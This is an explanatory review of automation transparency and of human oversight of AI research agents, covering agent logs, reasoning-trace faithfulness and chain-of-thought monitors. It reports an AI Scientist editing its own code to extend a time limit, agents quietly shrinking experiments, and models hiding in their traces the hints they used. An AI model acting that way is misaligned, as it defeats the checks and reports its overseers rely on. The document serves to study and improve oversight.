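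In *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, Rajabiyazdi (2023) found 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured task performance, and grouped them by how many types of information they disclosed so that she could compare similar experiments. She presents one of these comparisons, based on ten studies, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and says it does not show that transparency improves performance on average.

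Her own experiment also found no evidence of a benefit. Twenty-four chemical engineering students used a machine-learning model to help them judge the condition of parts of a hydraulic system. They saw a graph of the factors behind the model's prediction, its decision rules, or both. A sample this small could have missed a modest effect.

### How the reviews can disagree

A review that covers too few studies can miss a real average benefit. Suppose transparency has an average effect of 0.3, but the true effect varies between systems with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each study measures its own system's effect with a standard error of 0.3. Ten studies would then put the average at about 0.3 ± 0.36, a range that includes zero. Eighty-one studies, the number that Rajabiyazdi gives for the Sargent review, would put it at about 0.3 ± 0.13, which excludes zero. Two reviewers could therefore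 disagree about a real benefit because one had fewer studies.

A designer needs to predict the effect of transparency on one new system rather than the average effect. Under the same assumptions, 95% of systems would have an effect between about −0.7 and 1.3, and transparency would make performance worse in about a quarter of them. More studies would estimate the average more precisely without narrowing this range. Rajabiyazdi could therefore be right that there is little evidence for transparency as a general principle, even if it helps on average.

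The reviews also counted different things. Sargent and colleagues define transparency to include explanations, confidence ratings and the raw data behind a prediction, which may have different effects. Van de Merwe and colleagues mostly noted whether each study reported an improvement. With this method, a small study that missed a real effect tends to count as evidence of no effect. "Performance" can mean speed, overall accuracy or correct rejections, so a review that pools them could report an improvement when people have only become quicker to accept good advice.

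Journals may also be less likely to publish experiments that find no effect, which would inflate the averages. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed this risk when she presented her results. Findings on explainable AI are also inconsistent, which is why Haag (2024) undertook a meta-analysis in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*.

### Nuclear operators and automated procedures

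The best evidence from professionals comes from three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, began with automation that controls individual components. For example, an interlock might stop a pump from starting while its inlet valve is shut. The transparent displays showed this activity next to the component on the screen, and separate displays let crews inspect controllers and programs in detail. In the second experiment, the system also announced what it was doing.

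According to the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, operators across the two experiments responded faster to disturbances, detected more process deviations, achieved more of their goals and found the work less complex. In the second experiment, they also reported better situation awareness when the announcements explained why equipment had failed. This result is weaker evidence because operators rated their own awareness, so the questionnaire may have measured their confidence in it.

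In the third experiment, an automated agent took over the plant's procedures and carried out a cold start-up. Two extra displays showed its current step, its alerts, and its past and planned actions. Operators with these displays were no better at achieving their goals or responding to disturbances, and they detected fewer deviations in the process and checked system information less often. This is apparently the 2009 experiment that Skraaning and colleagues cite when warning about distraction.

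Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that designers should be cautious about extending the principle from components to agents. The caution is sensible, but the third experiment changed the display as well as the automation. Information about a valve's controller had appeared beside the valve, where the operator was already looking, whereas information about the agent appeared on separate screens, so operators had to divide their attention between the agent and the plant. An agent display built into the plant display might have worked better.

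Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) also tested professionals. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, they asked 34 navigators to interpret information from a system that steers ships away from collisions and groundings. Tatasciore and colleagues count this among the studies of experts that generally support transparency, but also cite it as a reason for caution when decisions are urgent.

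### Too much reasoning

Adding to an explanation can also stop it from helping. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) had people supervise a convoy of three vehicles. A software agent called RoboLeader suggested detours, some of them wrong, and the researchers treated accepting a wrong suggestion as a sign of complacency.

In the first experiment, people had information only about their current route, and seeing the RoboLeader agent's reasons made them less complacent. When the researchers added information that made the situation ambiguous, complacency returned, performance fell, and people's trust matched the agent's reliability less closely. The extra detail made the advice harder to assess, and people seem to have responded by deferring to it.

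In the second experiment, people had information about both the current route and the proposed one. RoboLeader's reasons had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. One interpretation is that reasons help when they give the supervisor new information. A supervisor who already has information about both routes can compare them without the agent's reasons.

### Recommendations, attention and reliability

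Most experiments present extra information together with a recommendation, so they cannot show which of the two affects people. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) varied them separately. Participants chose between uninhabited vehicles. They received no extra information, some, or a lot, either with or without a recommendation. Both the information and the recommendations were sometimes wrong.

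Recommendations made people faster and more accurate but worse at judging whether the system's information was correct. Extra information made people faster, reduced their workload and increased their trust with or without a recommendation, but it significantly improved their choices only when they had one. People seemed to scrutinise the information less closely when they had a recommendation, so designers have to weigh that against the better decisions.

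*The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) used a similar task and found that transparency improved the use of advice only among people who were better at controlling their attention. An average improvement can therefore hide a group that gains nothing. Tired or interrupted supervisors might resemble that group, but the experiment compared different people, not the same people in different states.

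Time pressure makes the automation's advice harder to use, even with a transparent display. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. Transparency improved accuracy overall, but it did not reduce the harm done by the shorter deadline.

The automation's reliability may matter most in practice. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, in which more transparency led people to correctly reject the automation's advice more often when it was right 65% of the time, but not when it was right 90% of the time. In Short's two weather experiments, with 208 and 163 participants, transparency also tended to help most when forecasts were less reliable. Employers will prefer to automate work that machines do well, so transparency may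 help least in the systems they are most likely to install.

### Why an explanation can persuade without informing

People have little reason to read the explanations that reliable automation provides. If each recommendation takes ten seconds to check, a supervisor finds an error on average every 40 seconds of checking when one in four is wrong, but only about every 17 minutes when one in a hundred is wrong. She may reasonably skip most of the checks, until she accepts an error whose harm far outweighs the time she saved.

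A visible explanation can also make checking seem unnecessary. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) let people verify a decision aid's advice with a calculator, for a small financial penalty. People with the more transparent display used the calculator less, but their decisions were no more accurate. People took longer over high-stakes decisions than lower-stakes ones only when they had the less transparent display. Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking and faster decisions as benefits. That is reasonable, since accuracy did not fall, but the more transparent display also made people less cautious when the stakes were high.

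The explanation also comes from the system whose advice it is meant to help people check. The Recommender's graph put a green border around the vehicle it considered better on each factor. When the Recommender miscalculated, the border could appear around the wrong vehicle, so the graph supported the error. To catch it, a student had to look at the map instead.

Some errors do not show up in an explanation. In Short's first experiment, the forecasts were wrong because snowfall is hard to predict. The raw data supported them, so a careful reader would have had more reason to believe them. In the second experiment, the forecasting program had miscalculated, and the data could contradict its forecast. Transparency can reveal a bad calculation from good data, but if the data are misleading, the supervisor needs information from another source.

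### Designs that might raise correct rejections

Raising the stakes was the clearest way to get people to reject more wrong advice in these experiments. In Loft and colleagues' experiment, people rejected more wrong advice, checked more often and reported a higher workload when a decision carried a greater financial risk. An interface could mark the decisions with the worst consequences and allow more time for them, though people might learn to ignore the marks if almost every decision carried one.

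Designers can also put independent evidence where the supervisor will compare it with the explanation. The Recommender's graph could have a second row, taken directly from the map, that lists every condition on the vehicle's path. A missing rain symbol would then leave an obvious gap. Bainbridge's objection applies here, because a computer that can find the gap can also correct the advice. The second row is most useful if it comes from a separate source and the supervisor has to judge which source is right. Ecological displays do something similar when they show an imbalance that could mean either a leak or a faulty meter.

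Designers could also delay the recommendation until the supervisor has examined the evidence and made a provisional choice. Supervisors might then examine the evidence as closely as people did when they saw information without a recommendation, and still benefit from the machine's advice. This would take longer, so it suits decisions that can wait. None of the experiments described here tested such a delay.

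Feedback could target people who trust the automation too much or too little. In the experiment in *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, the system told such people to take their time and check the display carefully. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that research on people working with AI should test how they learn. The students in the 2024 experiment found out after every mission whether the advice had been right. Many supervisors find out much later or never, so they have less chance to learn which explanations to doubt.

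Such designs are hard to test at realistic error rates. A quarter of the advice was wrong, so the 131 students saw a total of 3,275 wrong recommendations with each display. If one recommendation in a hundred had been wrong, they would have seen only 131, or one per student. Researchers can insert more errors to get a usable measurement, but frequent errors keep people alert, as they probably did in Seppelt and Lee's driving experiment.

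## Research logs that let people reconstruct what an AI agent did

An AI research agent is a language model connected to tools that let it search the literature, propose hypotheses, write and run code, and report the results. Scientists are often asleep or doing something else while the agent works, whereas a driver using cruise control still watches the road. A stretch of this autonomous work is a research run, and anything the run uses or produces is an artifact. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of an hour and a half with 302 artifacts: 207 papers, 24 hypotheses, 40 experiments, 29 findings and 2 syntheses. Spending one minute on each artifact would take about five hours, more than three times as long as the run.

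A plant operator is present while the process runs, and an alarm sounds if a reading crosses a limit, but a researcher may start a run in the evening and return to finished work. Suh and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and engineers whose runs lasted from under 30 minutes to more than 19 hours. There is less time pressure than in a cockpit, because a finished run doesn't get worse while someone reads it. The hard part is an earlier step in the intervention chain, noticing that anything is wrong, because a mistake can leave the program running and set off no alarm. One of the 12 discovered by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. Another had a whole experiment invalidated by one incorrect if-statement, and caught the error only because an expert could tell that the result looked suspicious.

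### Complete and legible logs

A log is complete if it records every action the agent took, along with each action's inputs and outputs. It is legible if a person can use it to reconstruct, in the time available, which decisions shaped a result and why. Unlike completeness, legibility depends on who is reading the log and what they want to know.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) gives an example of a complete log that is nearly useless. Researchers asked Magentic-One, a team of five cooperating agents, which two birthplaces of US presidents are furthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. Reading them to check the answer, which is two city names, would take about half an hour.

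Most of a log like this has no bearing on the answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs, each about 12 steps long, in which agents carried out tasks on websites. Only a quarter of the steps were needed to trace or verify the answer. The rest included page loads, scrolls, failed clicks and abandoned searches.

A readable log of that quarter needs a complete log alongside it, so that readers who doubt the selection can check what it left out. The selection can miss evidence. HANSEL uses a language model to select pages, and it found 86% of the pages that human annotators had marked as evidence.

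Complete records can also expose faults that aren't visible in the finished paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested whether a language model could detect three faults in research produced by AI systems. In data leakage, information from the test data gets into the training. In metric misuse, the system reports whichever measures look favourable. In post-hoc selection, it tries several methods and reports only the best. Given only the paper, the model was right 45.5% of the time about data leakage, 49.0% about metric misuse and 53.5% about post-hoc selection, which is about as accurate as guessing. With the logs and code as well, it was right 80.0%, 73.5% and 70.0% of the time. People may do worse than the model with the same records, because they get tired.

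### Goals, decisions and artifacts

All 12 of the people whom Suh and colleagues interviewed had trouble reconstructing what an agent had decided and why. Several had built their own remedies. One had made a table by hand with a row for each brain area, a column for each phase of the task, and the verdict on a hypothesis in each cell. Atlas, the workspace that the team then designed, organises a run at three levels:

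- The goal level covers what the run was for.
- The decision level covers what the agent chose, what it considered and what it set aside.
- The artifact level covers what the agent produced.

Atlas shows the agent's decisions as a tree with the research goal at its root. Each node is one turn of the agent's work, and clicking it opens a card that explains what the agent did and how the step was meant to serve the goal. Branches show which options the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out, with its recorded reasons. Readers can also arrange the artifacts in six ways, including a timeline, a table and a graph of which experiment tested which hypothesis. Artifacts and the turns that produced them link to each other.

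Suh and colleagues illustrate this with an invented researcher who wants to know why language models that look up documents still fail at some reasoning tasks. He groups the papers by topic and sees that few concern questions that combine several facts. The tree shows that the agent ruled out this direction because it considered the question underspecified, and he marks the direction as worth revisiting. He traces a striking finding back to its experiment and sees that the agent counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected wording exactly. He thinks this is too strict, so he no longer knows whether the finding is about reasoning or phrasing.

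Like the abstraction hierarchy, this arrangement puts the purpose at the top and lets the reader move down to the means. But its links have a weaker basis than those in DURESS, where physical laws connect the heater to the water temperature. Atlas relies on the agent's own account of how a step served the goal and which alternatives it set aside. At some stages, the agent's instructions ask for two or three deferred options unless only one path was plausible. A deferred branch therefore shows that the agent named an alternative, perhaps mainly because the instructions required one.

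### What the Atlas study measured

Suh and colleagues tested Atlas with 14 researchers, most of whom were used to skimming what agents produced. Each submitted two research questions of their own, and the agent carried out a run on each. The 28 runs averaged 84 minutes, 170 artifacts, 22 deferred options and 6 ruled-out ones. Each researcher reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in a standard workspace with a chat panel beside a file viewer. They had about 20 minutes per run for tasks that included tracing its course, finding a decision they would have made differently and choosing a next step.

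| Median rating | Standard workspace | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Decision transparency (1 to 7) | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Making sense of the artifacts (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Workload (0 to 20) | 12.0 | 8.8 |

All 14 participants preferred Atlas for understanding what the agent had decided and why. Their confidence about what to do next also rose, which was the strongest effect in the study. Atlas helped less with connecting the work to the research goal, and five people rated the two workspaces equally on this. Three preferred the standard workspace for keeping their place.

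Both workspaces held the same kinds of information, including the pursued, deferred and ruled-out options. People using the chat transcript could ask the agent for a summary or a table, but they still had trouble finding the alternatives in a long narrative. This supports treating a log's legibility as separate from its completeness.

However, none of the measures scored correctness. The survey measured decision transparency by asking how far people agreed with statements such as "I could tell why the agent made the choices it made," and someone who had confidently misunderstood the run would also agree. The study shows that people felt they understood more, but Suh and colleagues acknowledge that it does not establish that people verified the agent's work better. One of the three statements on decision transparency was about directions the agent had considered but not pursued. Atlas was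 built to display these, so some improvement on that statement was almost guaranteed.

The workload comparison also has a small flaw. The runs that people reviewed in the standard workspace happened to contain about a quarter more artifacts, an average of 190 compared with 151. Most of the extra artifacts were papers, which people may have ignored, but any effect they had would have been to make the standard workspace feel more demanding.

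There is one report of Atlas exposing a real mistake. Six of the researchers kept using it for about a week. One of them had concluded from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but then saw in the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. However, most of the six stayed in the chat and did not discover the artifact views on their own, so a good display may go unused unless something in the chat directs people to it.

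### A graph drawn by a second agent

Atlas is for reviewing finished runs. *Graph of Trace* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a display that grows while the agent works, so a scientist could in principle step in before an early mistake spreads.

The research agent reports each subtask after finishing it. A second AI agent, the monitor, turns the report into a node and decides which earlier nodes it depends on. An ordinary program then checks each node's format, rejects nodes that depend on a missing node or form a loop, and adds the rest to a graph that nobody can edit afterwards. For example, if the research agent trains three models on the same data, the graph shows three parallel branches leading from one node. Clicking a node shows its description and the files it produced.

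Five experts in AI, neuroscience and biology tried the system on seven research tasks, mostly analyses of brain recordings. They judged 101 of 103 nodes and 120 of 125 links to be accurate. They rated its usability at 4.29 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 2.51 for reading the raw dialogue, logs and code.

Two features of the ratings cast doubt on the usability comparison. One of the seven ratings for the raw material is 0.8, although the scale starts at 1. Each of the seven is also exactly 40%, 60% or 80% of the graph's rating for the same task. This suggests that the experts, or whoever processed their answers, scored the raw material as a fraction of the graph's rating. If so, the raw material could not have scored higher than the graph.

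The accuracy figures are more useful, but they measure only how well the graph matched what the agent did, so a graph that accurately recorded a flawed experiment could still score 100%. The evaluation did not test whether the experts caught errors in the research.

The monitor sometimes failed to link a final report in the graph to all the experiments behind it. After a long run, it sometimes attached a new line of work to the end of the previous one, which made independent experiments appear to depend on each other. The system also relies on the research agent to report its work, so a step the agent never reports would be missing from the graph. Gao and colleagues found that late reports usually arrived with the next one.

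### Studies that did score correctness

Two studies of simpler work, in which agents answer questions by browsing the web, did check whether people reached the right answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) introduced an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each linked to the relevant part of the log. Twelve employees of a large technology firm each judged four answers with this interface and four with an ordinary log. Half of the answers were wrong.

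People were right 77% of the time with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary log, and they found errors faster. But their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the whole gain in accuracy came from accepting two more right answers. Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment with uninhabited vehicles showed the same pattern.

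HANSEL reopens the web pages that the agent relied on, with the same filters and search terms, and highlights the evidence. If the agent searched in the wrong town, the user can change the town on the page and see the right result. Zhang and colleagues tested 14 people with and without HANSEL, giving them the agent's step-by-step log both times. With HANSEL, people took an average of 130 seconds to reach a correct answer, compared with 168 seconds without it, and were more confident. When the agent was wrong, they submitted the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without. That difference is far too small to show that HANSEL helped people catch errors, but a study this small could easily miss a real benefit.

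An earlier experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues bears more directly on trees and graphs. Twelve people judged answers using three kinds of summary. They caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that cited its evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain part of the difference. But people who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the process looked reasonable.

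Atlas and Graph of Trace both show a run as a picture of its process, so they may lead readers to make the same mistake. An experiment can follow sensible steps and still contain a wrong number in one of them. Unlike the flowchart, Atlas also shows the alternatives, which gives an expert something to disagree with. Researchers should test whether this is enough for people to catch errors, for example by inserting a known error into each run and counting how many people find it.

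### Oversight in a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh, writing for the research institute Data & Society, observed a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary scientific tasks. They argue that effective oversight requires users to have adequate knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, observe its actions sufficiently, have meaningful control over its behaviour, and intervene in time when it fails. Timely intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button doesn't help users who can't tell when to press it. In the systems they observed, builders tended to add buttons and approval prompts but neglect users' knowledge of the system and ability to observe it.

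The team found the most striking error only by auditing the run, or reviewing afterwards how the agent had reached its answer. The task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the flies. Instead, it used one fly with plenty of data to represent the whole group. By chance, this fly's speeds were close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance and passed. The lead researcher, whom the report calls Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong."

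Ryo monitored the agent's work while it was under way by checking a plot, without a live feed of the agent's actions. The agent had to label each video frame according to whether a fly's leg was planted or swinging. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so the two lines on the plot should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they don't, something has gone wrong before the labelling starts. The plot also had a line across it marking the speed threshold that separated planted from swinging.

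Ryo knew that the plot would not show one kind of error. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one. If an agent passes data between them without correcting for this, every label shifts by one frame, but the lines still alternate and the plot still looks plausible.

Steering means setting the agent's task and limits before it starts. The team argued about how much to put in the prompt. A minimal prompt gave the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps and helper code. The supervisor worried that a detailed prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that the agent would only have to assemble it. That help is useful to someone who just wants the work done, but specifying every step takes so much effort that there is little point in delegating. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, and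 the maximal one cost more to run.

These cases come from one laboratory whose job is to scrutinise agents, so they cannot show how often ordinary users would catch such errors. They do show that an expert like Ryo looks for a relationship that has to hold if the analysis is sound, rather than a list of the agent's actions.

### What corresponds to a mass balance

The alternating legs let Ryo see a fault without anyone having to predict its cause, as the mass balance does for the operator of DURESS. Experiments don't generally obey a conservation law, but many have relationships that must hold if they were carried out correctly.

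| Constraint | An error that breaks it | An error that slips through |
|---|---|---|
| Samples analysed plus samples excluded equals samples planned | Most of the data never reached the analysis | The samples were a poor choice |
| No item appears in both the training and the test data | The model trained on some of the test questions | The model trained on reworded copies of them |
| Every reported number recomputes from the saved data | A number is invented or out of date | The code has a bug, which recomputing repeats |
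| Experiments reported equals experiments run | The agent reported only the best of ten | The agent tried ten variations within one experiment |

The hidden limit of 20 samples is a real error that the first constraint would have caught. Suppose an experiment was meant to test a language model on 2,000 questions, and the agent excluded none. The balance is:

2,000 planned − 20 analysed − 0 excluded = 1,980 unaccounted for

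This gap corresponds to the missing 1.5 kg of water per second in the leaking reservoir. It also matters for the result, because if the model answers 85% of the questions correctly, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points with 20 questions and 1.6 with 2,000.

A careful reader might catch this even without the log. With 20 questions, every possible score is a multiple of 5%, while with 2,000, only about one possible score in a hundred is. A results table that reads 85%, 70%, 90% and 75% is therefore a reason to check how many questions there were. Similar reasoning shows that the rating of 0.8 in the evaluation of Graph of Trace is impossible.

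A count of the different flies would have shown that the agent relied on only one, but a count of the rows might have looked normal because the agent had in effect copied that fly's data to stand in for the others. The shifted labels are harder to catch, because every frame still has a label and rerunning the code repeats the shift. A program could still find the error, even though the plot looks fine, by comparing each label with the speed in the same frame. After a one-frame shift, the two disagree wherever the leg changes between planted and swinging.

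A computer should make these comparisons and raise the alarm, as with Bainbridge's target values. The checks should also run where the agent can't change them, because an agent that can edit the code could change a time limit or a sample count. Passi and Singh recount that when the company Sakana AI tested its AI Scientist, some experiments exceeded their time limit, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

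No such check would catch an error of judgement. In the invented example from Atlas, the agent used a scoring rule that was too strict, and all its numbers would have added up. They would also add up if an agent dropped a promising hypothesis, studied two families of models when the question concerns six, or removed inconvenient measurements as outliers and counted them as excluded. To catch these errors, a reviewer has to know the field and be able to see that the agent made a choice. A decision tree is most useful for this kind of review, and having an expert look for missing samples would waste their attention.

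### The person who reads the log

This leaves the hardest errors to human judgement. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) think that judgement is getting worse. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", which extends Bainbridge's point about unused skills to people who supervise AI agents. A scientist who no longer writes analysis code will find it harder to spot errors in an agent's code.

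Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop, though they don't present a case in which every step has occurred. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and train the next version accordingly. But tired users tend to approve whatever reads fluently. The next version would then learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, making users even less likely to look closely.

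They argue that better explanations and richer logs are necessary but not enough to solve the problem. People rarely engage with every detail of an explanation, and the explanation can be wrong or lead them to settle on an opinion too early. No interface makes up for hours of approving prompts, or for a reviewer who doesn't know the subject. The results with HANSEL and the requirements checklist fit this view, since both made people faster and more confident without clearly making them better at catching errors.

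The evidence for a lasting decline is weaker. Much of it comes from other activities, such as writing essays with a language model, or from programmers' own accounts of losing concentration. Supervising research agents could plausibly have the same effect, but showing this would require testing the same supervisors repeatedly over months.

Several of the proposed remedies would help people review logs better in any case. Reviewers could record their own view before they see the agent's. A program could compare the agent's summary with the raw record of its actions, which might have flagged the dataset that the agent in Atlas failed to retrieve. Organisations could occasionally have people do the work without AI, and could watch for reviews that get shorter as the runs get more complicated. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviews in this way is also workplace surveillance, which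 managers could use for other purposes.

The most informative remedy is to plant known errors in the agent's output and count how many the reviewer finds. This gives the score that the Atlas study lacked and a rough estimate of how many real errors the reviewer missed. If a reviewer finds 6 of 10 planted errors and 3 real ones, and the real errors are about as hard to find as the planted ones, there were probably about 3 / 0.6 = 5 real errors, of which two remain. The estimate is crude with numbers this small, and subtle errors of judgement are hard to plant convincingly. Whoever plants the errors also has to keep a list and remove them afterwards, or any the reviewer missed will end up in the paper.

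## Reasoning traces as a display of an AI system's intent

A log records what an agent did, but often not why. Atlas adds the agent's own account of its choices. A reasoning trace, the text a language model writes while working towards an answer or action, is a more detailed account of the same kind.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating each from all the text so far, including what it has just written. Developers train reasoning models to write at length before they answer, so each written step becomes part of the input for the next. Given 17 × 24, a model might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then use both numbers to reach 408. Similarly, before an agent acts, it might write that the full dataset loads slowly and that it will try 20 samples first, and then issue the command.

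A reasoning trace looks much like the intent display that pilots lacked at Strasbourg, since it shows the next action and the reason for it, in plain language, before the action happens. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* ("chain of thought" is another name for the trace) reports that monitoring traces for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring a model's actions and outputs alone.

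A cockpit mode indicator displays the same stored value that determines how the autopilot flies the aircraft. Unless something is broken, the indicator cannot show "flight path angle" while the aircraft flies in vertical-speed mode. An AI model, however, generates its reasoning trace in the same way as any other text, and nothing forces the stated reason to match the calculation behind the action. In this respect, a trace is more like a pilot's spoken call-out, which can be wrong even when the pilot believes it.

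A trace can still influence the action, because the model calculates later tokens partly from earlier ones. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested this by cutting traces short or inserting mistakes. If the final answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the missing or altered steps to reach it.

### Faithful, legible and monitorable traces

A trace is faithful to the extent that its steps correspond to what determined the output. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses roughly this definition. A trace is legible if a reader can follow it, and monitorable if a reader can use it to predict the behaviour that matters to them.

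Suppose a research agent tries seven ways of excluding data and keeps the one that gives a significant result. Its supervisor wants to know about any selective reporting. The table shows three hypothetical reasoning traces.

| Trace | Legible | Faithful | Monitorable for selective reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Five readings came from a faulty sensor, so I will exclude them." | Yes | No | No |
| "excl v7 signif, v1–6 not. keep v7" | Barely | Yes | Yes, for a reader who can decode it |
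| "I have tried seven exclusions and only this one is significant. The sensor was probably faulty, so I will use it." | Yes | Only partly, because the sensor was not the reason | Yes |

The first trace is the most dangerous because it is the easiest to read and gives the supervisor no reason to look further. The third gives a false reason but mentions the seven attempts, which is all the supervisor needs. An unfaithful trace is therefore often enough for a supervisor if it includes the relevant fact.

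*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, measures monitorability by giving traces to a second language model, the monitor, and asking it to detect particular behaviour. The score is the share of bad cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of good cases it clears. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The paper found that leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer traces were typically easier to monitor.

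A monitor with a good score can still give a human reviewer mostly false alarms when bad runs are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of bad runs and clears 95% of good ones, for a score of 0.86. If one run in 1,000 is bad, then out of 100,000 runs it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 4,995. Fewer than 2% of its alarms are real, and a reviewer may come to distrust them, as pilots did their ground proximity warnings.

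### The hint test

Researchers cannot simply look up what determined a model's answer, so they plant an influence and check whether the trace mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the procedure:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Give it the same question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C.
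3. If the answer changes to C, count the hint as having influenced the model. Discard every other case.
4. Check whether the trace for the changed answer acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose traces acknowledge the hint. If the hint changes 200 answers and 50 of their traces acknowledge it, the rate is 25%.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested how often reasoning models acknowledge in their traces that they used a hint placed in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39%. According to Young, who reports both figures, the traces that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so a reader could not take length as a sign of candour.

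Young's own experiment tested 12 open-weight models. Each answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the overall rate was 69.7%. Larger models did not have clearly higher rates.

These results do not show that traces have become more faithful since 2025. Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, which scored 74.8% in the second, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit and his criteria for acknowledgement were broader. The provider may also have updated the model between the two tests.

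The kind of hint mattered a great deal. Young scored the traces in two ways. In one, a language model judged whether the trace relied on the hint to reach its answer. In the other, a program accepted any trace that contained telltale words such as "professor" and passed the rest to a panel of language models.

| Hint | Changed answers | Rate from the judge | Rate from the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
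| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

In the second row, nearly every trace mentioned the professor, but the judge found that only about half relied on the professor's opinion. The others presumably mentioned it and then argued for the answer on other grounds. A supervisor could learn from almost any of these traces that a professor had given an opinion, but many of them would mislead the supervisor about whether that opinion decided the answer.

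Some answers may have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint. The table omits a sixth hint, which moved the target answer to the top of the list. With this hint, the answer changed in only 186 of 5,976 runs. If all of these changes happened by chance, a similar number of the 650 changes in the first row might have too, and the traces for those changes would be faithful without mentioning the hint. In the extreme case, excluding those changes would raise the 35.5% in that row to about 50%. Chance matters much less for the other rows, which have more changes.

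A supervisor can use such rates to judge how strongly the absence of any mention of a shortcut in a trace suggests that none was used. Suppose 10 of 100 research results depend on an improper shortcut, and the traces for those results mention it 70% of the time. Seven traces would reveal the shortcut, and 3 of the remaining 93 results, or about 3%, would still be affected. If the rate were 35.5%, about 7% of the remaining results would be affected. At that lower rate, the absence of a mention would be only modest evidence that nothing is wrong, while a mention would be a very good reason to investigate.

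A supervisor who reads only the final answer learns even less. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation for some of the gap may be that the prompt told the models to select one option, and a short answer leaves little room to mention the hint.

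*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* describes another sign of unfaithfulness, which can appear in ordinary work, where nobody plants hints. A model may give the same answer to two logically contradictory questions, with different reasoning for each. The paper found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

### Tasks too hard to do without writing

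In the hint test, a model doesn't need to write anything to take the hint, because picking option C is easy. The case for traces is stronger when the model needs them to do the work. It runs as follows:

1. A model calculates each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of consecutive steps before it has to write something.
2. Some tasks need more consecutive steps than that.
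3. To do such a task, the model has to feed its intermediate results back in at the first layer, and it can do this only by writing them down.
4. It writes them in language that a reader can follow.
5. The behaviour that worries the supervisor requires a task of this kind.

If all five premises hold, the behaviour cannot happen without leaving readable steps in the trace. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that noted that traces tend to be faithful when a model cannot perform well without them.

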